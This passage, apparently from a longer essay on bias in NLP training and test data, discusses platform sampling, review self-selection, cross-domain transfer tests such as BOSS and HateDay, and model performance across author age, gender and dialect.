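The platform may also determine which posts a researcher can collect. In *Biases in Research Using Social Data*, Castillo warns that platforms' sampling methods are often opaque, citing as an example a 2013 comparison by Morstatter and colleagues of Twitter's free and complete streams for hashtags about Syria. Some accounts in any such sample belong to organisations or automated programs, which have no age or gender to record.

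Deletion is the hardest step to measure because a collector can't count posts that are already gone. Moderators remove abusive posts, which toxicity datasets need. Users increasingly choose formats that disappear automatically, and some of the people Ofcom interviewed preferred Instagram Stories to permanent posts. Governments also force people to delete posts. Filterwatch reports that in July 2026 Iranian authorities made the holders of dozens of Instagram accounts, including ordinary people and local businesses, take down their existing content and put up a standard notice. Anyone collecting Persian Instagram comments after that would have missed whatever people had written under the deleted posts.

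### Persian tweets compared with friends' accounts

Even if the right people post and the collector finds them, their tweets might give a poor picture of how they feel. In *Emotion Alignment*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and Kasaei (2025) tried to measure this for Persian speakers on X.

They advertised on their own X accounts and recruited 105 people, 63 men and 42 women aged 17 to 33, with an average age of just under 22. Each had to have posted at least 50 recent tweets and 20 images. A classifier sorted each participant's 50 latest tweets into five emotions. Meanwhile 393 friends, partners and relatives rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, how much the participant had recently shown each emotion in real life. The averages came out like this:

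| Emotion | Friends' ratings | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Sadness | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 20.1% | 24.4% |
| Anger | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Intense emotions, such as love or nostalgia | 22.8% | 20.5% |

Elahimanesh and colleagues compared two such columns by adding up the absolute differences and subtracting the total from 100. The average similarity was 75.88% for tweets but 28.67% for images, in which participants mostly looked happy. The researchers conclude that tweets are a reliable indicator of real-world emotions.

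That seems too strong. Friends spread their ratings quite evenly over the five emotions, so a high score is easy to get. Based on the averages in the table, the tweets score about 79 against the friends' ratings, but a guess of 20% for every emotion scores about 84. The classifier also mislabels about a quarter of tweets, which could raise or lower the measured similarity. It is more believable that the tweets are less happy and somewhat sadder than the people who wrote them.

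Even a perfect match would have shown only that young, active X users tweet much as they feel. All the participants used X, so the study can't show whether tweets used as training data cover how other Persian speakers express emotion.

### Why reviews have so many fives and so few threes

Reviewing is voluntary, and people who feel strongly are the most likely to write reviews. Castillo cites research showing that users mention extreme or positive experiences more readily than negative or common ones. In shop reviews, the result is a J-shaped distribution of ratings, with a small peak at one star, very few ratings in the middle and a tall peak at five. In *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009) attributed this shape to people mostly buying things they expect to like and to buyers with moderate opinions tending not to post them.

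A made-up example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 people buy a product, and that 10% of the delighted and the furious write a review, compared with 2% or 3% of everyone in between:

| Opinion | Buyers | Share who write | Reviews | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 350 | 10% | 35 | 63% |
| 4 stars | 300 | 3% | 9 | 16% |
| 3 stars | 200 | 2% | 4 | 7% |
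| 2 stars | 100 | 3% | 3 | 5% |
| 1 star | 50 | 10% | 5 | 9% |

The average rating is 3.8 among buyers and 4.2 among reviewers, and the share of three-star opinions falls from 20% to about 7%. Zhang's polarity benchmark has no three-star reviews, so a sentiment model trained on it gets very few examples of lukewarm opinions, although they may be common in a survey that every customer has to fill in.

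### Buyers' traits from donated Amazon histories

Star ratings show self-selection by opinion, but the review collections have no age or gender fields that would show self-selection by those traits. The closest substitute is the dataset in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Calacci and colleagues, 2024). It contains over 1.8 million purchases made from 2018 to 2022 by 5,027 American customers, who exported their own Amazon records and donated them. Most also answered questions about their gender, age range, household income, education and race.

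*Evaluating Amazon effects and the limited impact of COVID-19* describes each row as containing the order date, product code, title, price, quantity, category, the state Amazon shipped to, and an ID that links to the buyer's survey answers. The rows contain no reviews or star ratings, so the data can show who could have reviewed a product but not who did. If women made 70% of the purchases of a shampoo brand, they wrote 70% of its reviews only if men and women review their purchases at the same rate, which the data doesn't show.

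People who donate their purchase data are also volunteers. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compared the sample's total spending with Amazon's North American sales in each quarter. This is a sensible test of whether donors' spending rises and falls with that of other customers, but a sample with too few older buyers could still pass it.

The survey answers also show that an account's recorded traits may not match the reviewer's, because some people share accounts. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) kept only customers who didn't share their account and who described themselves as male or female, which left 3,449 of the 5,027. Since 97.5% of the individuals had answered male or female, most of the rest were presumably excluded for sharing an account. Even if Amazon published a gender for every account, it would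 sometimes describe another user of the account, such as the reviewer's spouse.

Language models don't guess a buyer's gender very well from purchases alone. Luca and colleagues gave models each person's purchases, 272 items on average, and got F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70 in a sample split almost evenly between men and women. The models relied on stereotypes, attributing vehicle lift kits and DVD players to men although women in the data bought them more often.

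### After free access ended

Until early 2023, an academic could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free through Twitter's API, the interface that lets programs request a platform's data. Twitter ended free access that year, and the cheapest paid plan at the time cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets. Reddit also began charging heavy users of its API in 2023 and cut off Pushshift, an archive from which researchers had been downloading Reddit posts in bulk.

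New collections of tweets have therefore become expensive or small, which gives researchers a reason to keep using old ones. The old collections reflect who was posting at the time. A detector trained on American political tweets from 2020 learned from a mostly Democratic group of posters, but would now be used on tweets from a different group.

The loss matters less for checking bias, because the API never supplied much demographic metadata. Platforms also collect different facts about their users. *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media* (Wang and Singh, 2023) notes that Facebook requires a gender and birth date to open an account, while LinkedIn requires neither but asks for a location. Researchers who wanted reliable demographic data already had to survey users and get their consent to link the answers to their accounts. Wang and Singh call this prohibitively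 expensive for studies of millions of users, especially since few people respond to surveys. It may be affordable for a test set, where a few thousand consenting authors with known ages and genders could support comparisons that aren't possible with 10 million anonymous tweets.

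## Experiments that test models on text from elsewhere

Differences between a platform's users and a model's target population matter only if they make the model worse. Researchers measure this with transfer tests, in which they train a model on text from one source and test it on text from another.

### The design of a transfer test

A full transfer test of two sources, A and B, produces three scores. Researchers train a model on A, then test it on text they held back from A and on text from B. They then train a second model on B and test it on B. If the first model does worse on B than on A, they can't tell why without the second model's score.

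Suppose a sentiment model trained on shop reviews scores 0.85 on other shop reviews and 0.60 on tweets. If a model trained on tweets scores only 0.62 on tweets, tweets are hard to classify, and changing the training data would hardly help. If it scores 0.80, most of the drop comes from training on a different source. Rooein and colleagues tested each of their trained Persian models only on the dataset it was trained on, so they had no score comparable to the 0.60.

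The two datasets also have to use their labels in the same way. If A's annotators counted every insult as hate speech and B's counted only insults aimed at a group, a model that learned A's definition perfectly could do badly on B because the definitions differ.

### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a classifier trained on A can be wrong on B. It covers tasks with two labels, such as positive and negative. Write h for the classifier, e(h, A) for the share of A's texts that it gets wrong, and e(h, B) for the same share in B. Then:

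e(h, B) ≤ e(h, A) + ½d(A, B) + λ

The middle term, ½d(A, B), measures the distance between the sources. Two classifiers of the same type as h may disagree with each other more often on one source than on the other, and ½d(A, B) is the largest such difference that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the total error on A and B of the best joint classifier, h*, which is the single classifier of that type with the lowest total.

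The proof takes three steps:

1. On B, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong there plus how often h and h* disagree there.
2. They disagree on B at most ½d(A, B) more often than they do on A.
3. On A, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most e(h, A) + e(h*, A) of the time.

Adding these up gives the limit, since e(h*, A) + e(h*, B) is λ. For example, if h is wrong on 10% of A, the distance term is 0.15, and h* is wrong on 3% of each source, then h is wrong on at most 31% of B.

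Researchers can estimate the distance without labels from B by training another classifier to tell A's texts from B's. If it does no better than chance, classifiers of that type cannot distinguish the sources, and if it is always right, the distance is at its maximum. Estimating the distance from samples adds a term to the limit, and that term shrinks as the samples grow.

The limit is often too high to be useful. If the classifier that separates the sources is wrong on 20% of each, the distance term is 0.6 or more, which exceeds the error from tossing a coin. When Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance on Amazon reviews, with clothing as B, it was well above one half for books and DVDs. Training on more distant product types did lead to more errors on clothing, so the estimates were still useful for ranking sources.

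λ is a bigger problem, because nobody can estimate it without labelled texts from B, and a developer who had plenty of those could simply train on them. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews, since a classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for any product. That's reasonable for toasters and novels but less so for people who use words differently. If teenagers and octogenarians write "That was a sick performance!" equally often, the distance between their texts is zero and the whole difference in meaning is in λ.

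The limit also applies only to the average over B, so it guarantees nothing for a small group of authors within B.

Ben-David and colleagues extended the theory to cases where developers have many labelled texts from A and a few from B. In a worked case with values close to those for their Amazon data, the best choice under the formula is to ignore A completely once there are about 3,130 labelled texts from B, however many A can supply. Their experiments showed the same pattern. A few thousand labelled tweets can therefore be more useful than millions of shop reviews for classifying tweets.

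### Training on books and testing on kitchen appliances

The Amazon reviews in those experiments came from an earlier study, *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007), which collected 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews each for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A classifier trained on the book reviews can learn that "well-written" is praise, but it has little chance to learn that "reliable" is too.

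Structural correspondence learning helps a model trained on reviews of one kind of product work on reviews of another. It starts from "pivots", words such as "good" and "terrible" that mean much the same for every product. If "reliable" appears alongside the same pivots in electronics reviews as "well-written" does in book reviews, the method treats the two words as similar. It can learn this from unlabelled reviews, so nobody has to label reviews of the new product.

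These four product types became a standard test. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) reports the accuracy of several models on a larger version of this test. Each type has 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative reviews, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares logistic regression, a simple classifier, with two neural networks.

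| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | BiLSTM | HATN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | DVDs | 81.1% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| Books | Kitchen | 76.4% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Books | Electronics | 75.5% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Kitchen | Electronics | 80.4% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| Kitchen | Books | 76.1% | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| Average over all pairs | | 77.1% | 83.5% | 86.5% |

Logistic regression did best when it was trained on one product type and tested on a similar one, such as books and DVDs, as expected from the theory. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) used the original reviews to compare logistic regression trained on a different product type with logistic regression trained on the type being tested. The error rates differed by up to 10 percentage points.

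This is a mild form of transfer because the shop and the star ratings that supply the labels stay the same. The neural networks also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Narrow datasets would be a modest problem if all changes of source were like this.

### From Amazon reviews to tweets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier transfer tests for often pairing nearly identical datasets, such as two sets of film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, tests models on much harder changes of source. It covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from elsewhere.

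To choose the sentiment datasets, they trained T5-large, a language model from Google, on 30,000 Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. The model had to label each text positive, negative or neutral. They then tested it on seven datasets:

| Test set | Texts | Labels | Average length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 95.6% |
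| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 132 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Sentences picked or written to be hard for models | 3 | 14 | 47.4% |

Yuan and colleagues put the last three in BOSS partly because the model did so badly on them. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but this selection makes its average drop in performance larger than a developer should expect from a typical change of source. The model did about as well on full-length reviews from IMDb and Yelp as on Amazon's.

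Changing websites therefore isn't enough to cause a large fall in scores. IMDb and SST both consist of film reviews, but their scores are 17 points apart. SST's texts are much shorter, and some are neutral. The neutral label can't fully explain the differences, since Yelp has it too, but it may mean something different on Twitter. A neutral review usually weighs good points against bad, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion.

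The fall of 41 points on tweets is hard to interpret because there is no T5-large trained on tweets to compare it with. But the paper also reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reached 68.9% on the same tweets when its prompt included some labelled Amazon reviews. The labels can therefore be predicted with at least that accuracy, so about 19 of the 41 points can't be due to tweets being hard to classify.

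Yuan and colleagues tried five standard training methods meant to make models more robust, but these helped little. Four left the score on tweets between 46% and 50%. The fifth, which combines models, raised it to 55% but cut accuracy on Amazon reviews from 91% to 51%. They also found that changes that improved sentiment models on Amazon reviews improved them less on other text, so the gap widened as the models got better.

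The toxicity models also lost accuracy on text from elsewhere. One was trained on Civil Comments, a collection of public comments from the commenting platform of that name. It was 87% to 89% accurate on other comments from the collection, but only 62% to 64% on a set of tweets containing explicit and veiled hate, and 66% to 69% on statements about minority groups generated by GPT-3. The figures are ranges because two tables in the paper give different results for the same kind of training.

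### Bangla reviews tested on posts and headlines

A more recent study, *BanglaSentNet* (Islam, Hossen and Mahmud, 2025), did a similar test in Bangla. It trained a system on 8,755 reviews, about three quarters of them from the shop Daraz. The system combines BanglaBERT, a language model for Bangla, with three smaller neural networks. The study then tested the system on four other collections without further training. The last column gives each score as a share of the 0.88 the system scored on its own reviews.

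| Test texts | Number | F1 | Share of home score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own reviews | part of 8,755 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Book reviews | 158,065 | 0.761 | 86% |
| General e-commerce reviews | 15,000 | 0.734 | 83% |
| Facebook and Twitter posts | 12,500 | 0.710 | 81% |
| News headlines | 8,000 | 0.672 | 76% |

The system retained 76% to 86% of its effectiveness. The paper's abstract puts this at 67% to 76%, but those are the raw F1 scores.

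General reviews from Bangladeshi shops should be the closest match to the training data, yet the system's score fell almost as much on them as on social media posts. Something other than the platform must account for much of the fall. The annotators of the other collections may have used different rules, or the 0.88 may overstate the system's performance. The paper repeatedly describes its training data as restaurant reviews, although the data section describes shopping sites, so it isn't entirely clear what the system was trained on.

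Islam and colleagues then trained the system on labelled texts from each new collection. Fifty texts raised F1 by 2.5 to 3.8 points, and 500 were enough to reach 90% to 95% of the score from full training. Full training improved the results by 13.4% for book reviews and 18.3% for headlines. Much of the earlier loss therefore came from the mismatch between sources rather than from the difficulty of the headlines. A few hundred labelled texts from the right source could repair much of the loss, provided that somebody knew about the mismatch.

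### HateDay and a random sample of one day's tweets

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on what people actually posted on Twitter, whereas the studies above all used datasets assembled for research. The team began with nearly every tweet from a 24-hour period starting on September 21, 2022, about 375 million tweets by 40 million users.

After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 for each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), for a total of 240,000. The country samples rely on the locations in users' profiles, so some tweets are probably assigned to the wrong country.

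Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was kept. To count as hateful, a tweet had to attack or threaten people over a characteristic such as gender, religion or politics, or promote violence. "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" counts only as offensive. Before starting, the annotators practised in batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. All three then gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, though high agreement is easier to reach when most tweets are plainly neutral.

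Hateful tweets made up an average of 0.7% of the twelve samples, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five publicly available detectors per sample, along with Perspective API, a widely used toxic comment detector. They also asked two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, whether each tweet was hateful. For comparison, they ran the same systems on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests for cases known to be difficult for detectors.

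Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay, though the HateDay figure includes results from some very weak models. The next table compares the two scores of the system that did best on each HateDay sample.

| Sample | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Nigeria | 65.7% | 30.9% |
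| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| United States | 52.9% or 58.9% | 12.3% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 52.9% or 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The paper gives two figures for the English academic datasets, which it also used for the United States. Choosing the best system for each sample roughly doubles the average on HateDay, to about 20%. The fall ranges from two points in French to 54 in Indonesian.

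The scores are also imprecise because each sample contains few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India. Perspective's score of 9.1% for Kenya has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The results for the general language models are a poor guide to what such models can do now. The Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 models tested were small versions from 2024, with 8 billion parameters each, and much stronger models have come out since. The scoring method also put them at a disadvantage. Average precision rewards a system for ranking tweets finely from most to least hateful, but Tonneau and colleagues asked each model for a yes or no three times per tweet and used the share of yes answers as the tweet's score, which allows only four possible scores for 20,000 tweets. The prompt also didn't include the annotators' definition of hate speech.

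### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

Average precision depends on prevalence, so part of the fall would have happened even if the detectors worked equally well on both kinds of data. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 posts, it would do the following:

| | 40% of posts hateful | 0.7% of posts hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 4,000 | 70 |
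| Hateful posts flagged | 3,200 | 56 |
| Other posts | 6,000 | 9,930 |
| Other posts flagged | 300 | about 497 |
| Precision | 91% | 10% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both columns. Its precision falls by 81 points only because there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake. To get back to 91% precision at the lower prevalence, it would have to flag only about one harmless post in 1,900, compared with one in 20 now.

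The 40% prevalence here is an assumption, unrelated to the average precision of 40% on the academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues don't report the share of hateful posts in those datasets, so we can't tell how much of the gap in average precision is due to differences in prevalence and how much to failed transfer. A detector that ranks posts at random has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so 9.4% on HateDay is around 13 times the chance level, while 40% on a dataset where 40% of posts are hateful would be no better than chance.

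Low precision makes the same work for moderators, though, whatever its cause. In the second column, they have to read about 550 posts to find 56 hateful ones. With the real detectors, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching over 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day for English. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most samples.

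Comparing two systems on the same tweets can separate failed transfer from the effect of prevalence. On the Nigerian sample, a detector trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6%. Prevalence is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. A full transfer test would compare a model trained on the target source with one trained elsewhere, and this comparison comes close. However, the local detector had an unfair advantage, because the HateDay annotators' guidelines drew partly on the definition of hate speech used to train it.

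### What the detectors got wrong

Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that the best systems rated most hateful. On average, 32% of the top 50 were offensive but not hateful. Offensive and hateful tweets share a lot of vocabulary, particularly swear words, and a detector that relies on such words will do worst where ordinary rudeness is common. Other tweets in the top 50 quoted hate speech to object to it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the original tweet.

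They also checked which hateful tweets the systems missed. Political hate was overrepresented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and gender-based hate was overrepresented in seven. Political hate makes up 66% of all hateful tweets in the German sample, but few academic datasets focus on it. Annotators were also more likely to have disagreed about the missed tweets.

Models tended to perform better when the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely matched those in real tweets. The correlation between this match and average precision was 0.76 across the twelve samples. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. English has by far the most labelled texts, over 590,000, but one of the lowest scores.

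I am cautious about treating the match as the cause, because there are only twelve samples and India may account for much of the pattern.

 India has both a close match and the highest prevalence, and high prevalence raises average precision by itself.

HateDay tests detectors only on tweets. Some of the academic datasets also consist of tweets, including at least two of the four for Nigeria, so the mix of posts can change even when the platform doesn't. Searching for slurs returns many hateful tweets about the groups those slurs target, while a random sample is mostly harmless chat, with some swearing and a little political abuse. The way collectors choose posts can therefore create a gap on its own, and recording "Twitter" as a dataset's source doesn't reveal it. Because HateDay covers a single day on one platform, it can't show how detectors would do on Instagram comments or in another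 year.

### What broad pretraining changes

Narrow training sets may matter less than they used to, because modern language models are pretrained on a huge range of text before anyone gives them a particular task. A developer can ask a model whether a tweet is positive without further training on Amazon reviews or anything else.

BOSS provides some of the best evidence for this among these studies. The table compares two T5 models trained on Amazon reviews with two general models that received only instructions.

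| Model | Amazon | Tweets | DynaSent | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on Amazon | 90.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 75.2% |
| T5-3B, trained on Amazon | 90.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 74.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions only | 75.7% | 37.6% | 54.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 85.6% | 68.3% | 74.5% | 77.0% |

GPT-3.5 was worse than the T5 models on Amazon reviews and better on everything else. The source of the examples in its prompt made little difference. On tweets, it scored 65.3% with a few labelled Amazon reviews in the prompt and 66.8% with a few labelled tweets, both slightly below its score with no examples.

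Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on text from elsewhere. The T5 models were pretrained on a large amount of web text, but after further training on Amazon reviews they still did badly on tweets, and the larger one was hardly better. LLaMA-7B, without that further training, did even worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who built a similar benchmark called GLUE-X, also concluded that pretraining helps models generalise but that a problem remains in many tasks. These are all old models, and the case for pretraining is probably stronger for current ones.

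Testing large language models on unfamiliar text is difficult because nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what the training data contains. Yuan and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included some of the test data, in which case its scores partly reflect memorization. The problem gets worse as a benchmark ages. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BOSS as a test for large language models, although its datasets had been public for years.

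Developers would still need test sets to choose between models even if pretraining completely solved the problem of narrow training sets, and a narrow test set can lead them to the wrong model. T5-large beats GPT-3.5 by five points on Amazon reviews but loses to it by 18 on tweets. In HateDay, an Indonesian detector beat Perspective by 90.2% to 65.5% on academic datasets but scored only 3.5% to Perspective's 11.1% on random tweets, although the margins of error on the last two scores are wide.

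Better test sets take a lot of annotation when the class of interest is rare. For Kenya, three annotators each read the same 20,000 tweets and found 31 hateful ones. At that rate, a test set with 500 hateful tweets would need a random sample of over 320,000 tweets. Comparing detectors' recall across Kenyan age groups would require even more tweets and a record of each author's age.

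## Model performance where the author's age, gender or dialect is known

A few text collections record one or two traits of their authors, and researchers have used them to compare a model's errors across groups. Much of the older work relies on reviews from Trustpilot, a Danish website where customers rate companies. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard used such sites in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* because hand-collected language samples were small and social media posts usually lacked reliable information about their writers.

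### Trustpilot reviewers and their profiles

Trustpilot users could put their gender and birth year in their profiles. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, gives these figures for the five countries with the most users:

| Country | Users | Age given | Gender known or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,424,000 | 7% | 62% |
| France | 741,000 | 3% | 53% |
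| Denmark | 671,000 | 23% | 87% |
| United States | 648,000 | 8% | 59% |
| Germany | 329,000 | 8% | 47% |

Only about 9% of these 3.8 million users gave an age. The gender figures are higher partly because Hovy guessed some missing genders from first names, so they overstate how many users declared their gender.

Hovy tested whether classifiers do better when they take the author's gender or age into account. For each country, Hovy trained one classifier on men's reviews and another on women's, and used each only on reviews by that gender. Hovy trained a third on an equal mix and used it on reviews by both. Hovy then did the same for reviewers under 35 and over 45. The sentiment data had equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive reviews, because women and older people gave higher ratings and a classifier could exploit that difference without learning anything about how they write.

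The separate classifiers did slightly better, raising average F1 across the five countries by 0.04 to 0.55 points on three tasks: classifying sentiment, identifying the type of company, and predicting the author's age with gender-specific classifiers or gender with age-specific ones. They scored higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. They scored lower in the other seven, and one of those drops was also significant, from 56.9 to 55.4 when Hovy split German reviewers by age to identify the type of company.

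A second study, *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (Hovy and Søgaard, 2015), used the profiles to look for bias in part-of-speech taggers, which mark each word as a noun, verb and so on. Developers usually trained these taggers on newspaper articles, in this case from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989 and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of the early 1990s, whose average readers were 55 and 47 years old. Hovy and Søgaard suspected that the taggers would work better on text by older people, so they labelled 600 English and 600 German sentences from Trustpilot by hand.

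| Language and tagger | Accuracy, under 35 | Accuracy, over 45 |
|---|---|---|
| German, TreeTagger | 87.4% | 89.4% |
| German, CRF++ | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| English, TreeTagger | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| English, CRF++ | 88.2% | 88.4% |

Three of the four differences were statistically significant, though the English ones were tiny. Younger people didn't use more words that were missing from the newspapers, so slang can't explain the gap. Their grammar did differ, with younger English reviewers using more verbs and particles and older ones stringing more nouns together, as journalists do. In German, the taggers made errors on sentences that drop the opening pronoun and start with a verb, such as "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"). Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, also found grammatical differences that hold across languages.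 For example, women were more likely to join two verb phrases with a word like "and".

### A control that removes the demographic labels

Both Trustpilot experiments predate transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) repeated Hovy's tasks with multilingual BERT, a transformer pretrained on text in 104 languages.

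In one study, researchers gave a language model extra training on Trustpilot reviews before training it to classify sentiment or topics. During the extra training, the model had to fill in hidden words and also predict whether the author was a man or a woman, or under 35 or over 45. In sentiment classification, the version trained with gender labels scored 68.6, and the original model scored 67.0. The gender labels may not explain this gain, because that version was also trained on many more reviews.

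To separate the effect of the reviews from that of the guessing exercise, Hung and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same reviews, with the same words hidden, but without the exercise. This copy scored 68.0, so training on the reviews accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6-point gain.

The original model also divided its capacity among 104 languages, so it may have improved because of the additional training in the four test languages. Hung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with models pretrained on a single language each. The table gives average F1 over the five countries. The last column shows the version that predicted the author's group from the context of each hidden word. A second version gave similar results.

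| Starting model, trait and task | No extra training | Reviews only | Reviews and author's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, gender, sentiment | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual, gender, topic | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Multilingual, age, sentiment | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Multilingual, age, topic | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Single-language, gender, sentiment | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Single-language, gender, topic | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
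| Single-language, age, sentiment | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Single-language, age, topic | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

In the single-language models, adding gender labels raised scores by at most half a point over using the reviews alone, a gain that Hung and colleagues call statistically insignificant. Adding age labels made the results worse.

For sentiment analysis of American and British reviews, having extra training text from the right source helped more than knowing the author's gender. Scores were on average 1.0 point lower when the extra training used social media posts with known author gender than when it used Trustpilot reviews.

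A statistical analysis of all the results still found a small benefit from gender labels, but none from age labels. The models are small by current standards, and a much larger one might benefit more from the labels, or even less.

The experiment tested whether demographic labels improve a model, not whether the model works equally well for everyone. Hung and colleagues also give scores by group, where the differences are larger. Without extra training, multilingual BERT scored 68.4 on the sentiment of women's reviews and 65.7 on men's. It scored higher on women's reviews in all five countries, by 1.9 to 4.4 points. Its sentiment scores for the two age groups were almost identical, but on topics it scored three points higher for the under-35s.

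The men's lower score can't come from a shortage of men in the labelled data, because both genders supplied the same number of reviews. Men's reviews may be harder to classify. A difference in scores between groups is therefore weak evidence that the data underrepresents one of them, until someone has tried training on more text from the lower-scoring group.

### African American English in tweets

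Larger gaps appear where groups differ in dialect. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary. Speakers may leave out a form of "to be", as in "he woke" for "he is woke", or use "be" for habitual actions, as in "he be walking to school". Many African Americans don't speak it, and some of its speakers aren't African American.

Twitter doesn't record dialect or race, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, inferred dialect from 59.2 million tweets with a known location. They looked up the racial make-up of each tweet's small census area, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and used a statistical model to link words to neighbourhoods. They then used the model's output to pick users whose language was at least 80% "African American-aligned" and a similar group of "white-aligned" users.

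They first tested language identification, in which software decides whether a text is in English. The popular tool langid.py classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Nearly all the tweets classified as not English were in English. When the researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's tool had marked as non-English, only three were clearly in another language.

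Parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, did worse on African American-aligned tweets than on white-aligned ones. On 100 tweets from each group, Google's SyntaxNet parser found 80.4% of the hand-marked grammatical relations in the white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in the African American-aligned ones. A Stanford parser found 71.0% and 50.0%. Blodgett and colleagues chose the users partly by their words, so their language is especially distinctive. The average gap between Black and white Twitter users would probably be smaller.

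The language of short tweets is harder to identify, and African American-aligned tweets tend to be short, so length could explain part of the difference. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, checked this with 20,000 tweets, 2,500 per group in each of four length bands. The table shows how often four tools recognised the shortest and longest tweets as English.

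| Tool | Up to 5 words, African American-aligned | Up to 5 words, white-aligned | Over 15 words, African American-aligned | Over 15 words, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The gap remains after controlling for tweet length, but among long tweets it is mostly small and, with Twitter's tool, reversed. Short tweets matter because 41.7% of the African American-aligned tweets had five words or fewer.

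Researchers collecting English tweets usually start by discarding those that software classifies as non-English. With Twitter's tool, this would remove 46% of the shortest African American-aligned tweets and 26% of the shortest white-aligned tweets. When a tool makes more errors on one group's writing, datasets filtered with it underrepresent that group.

The 2016 team also improved the software by having it accept a tweet as English if their own model classified its words as typical of African American, white or Hispanic neighbourhoods. On new tweets, the share of African American-aligned messages that the software recognised as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

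### Language models and dialect

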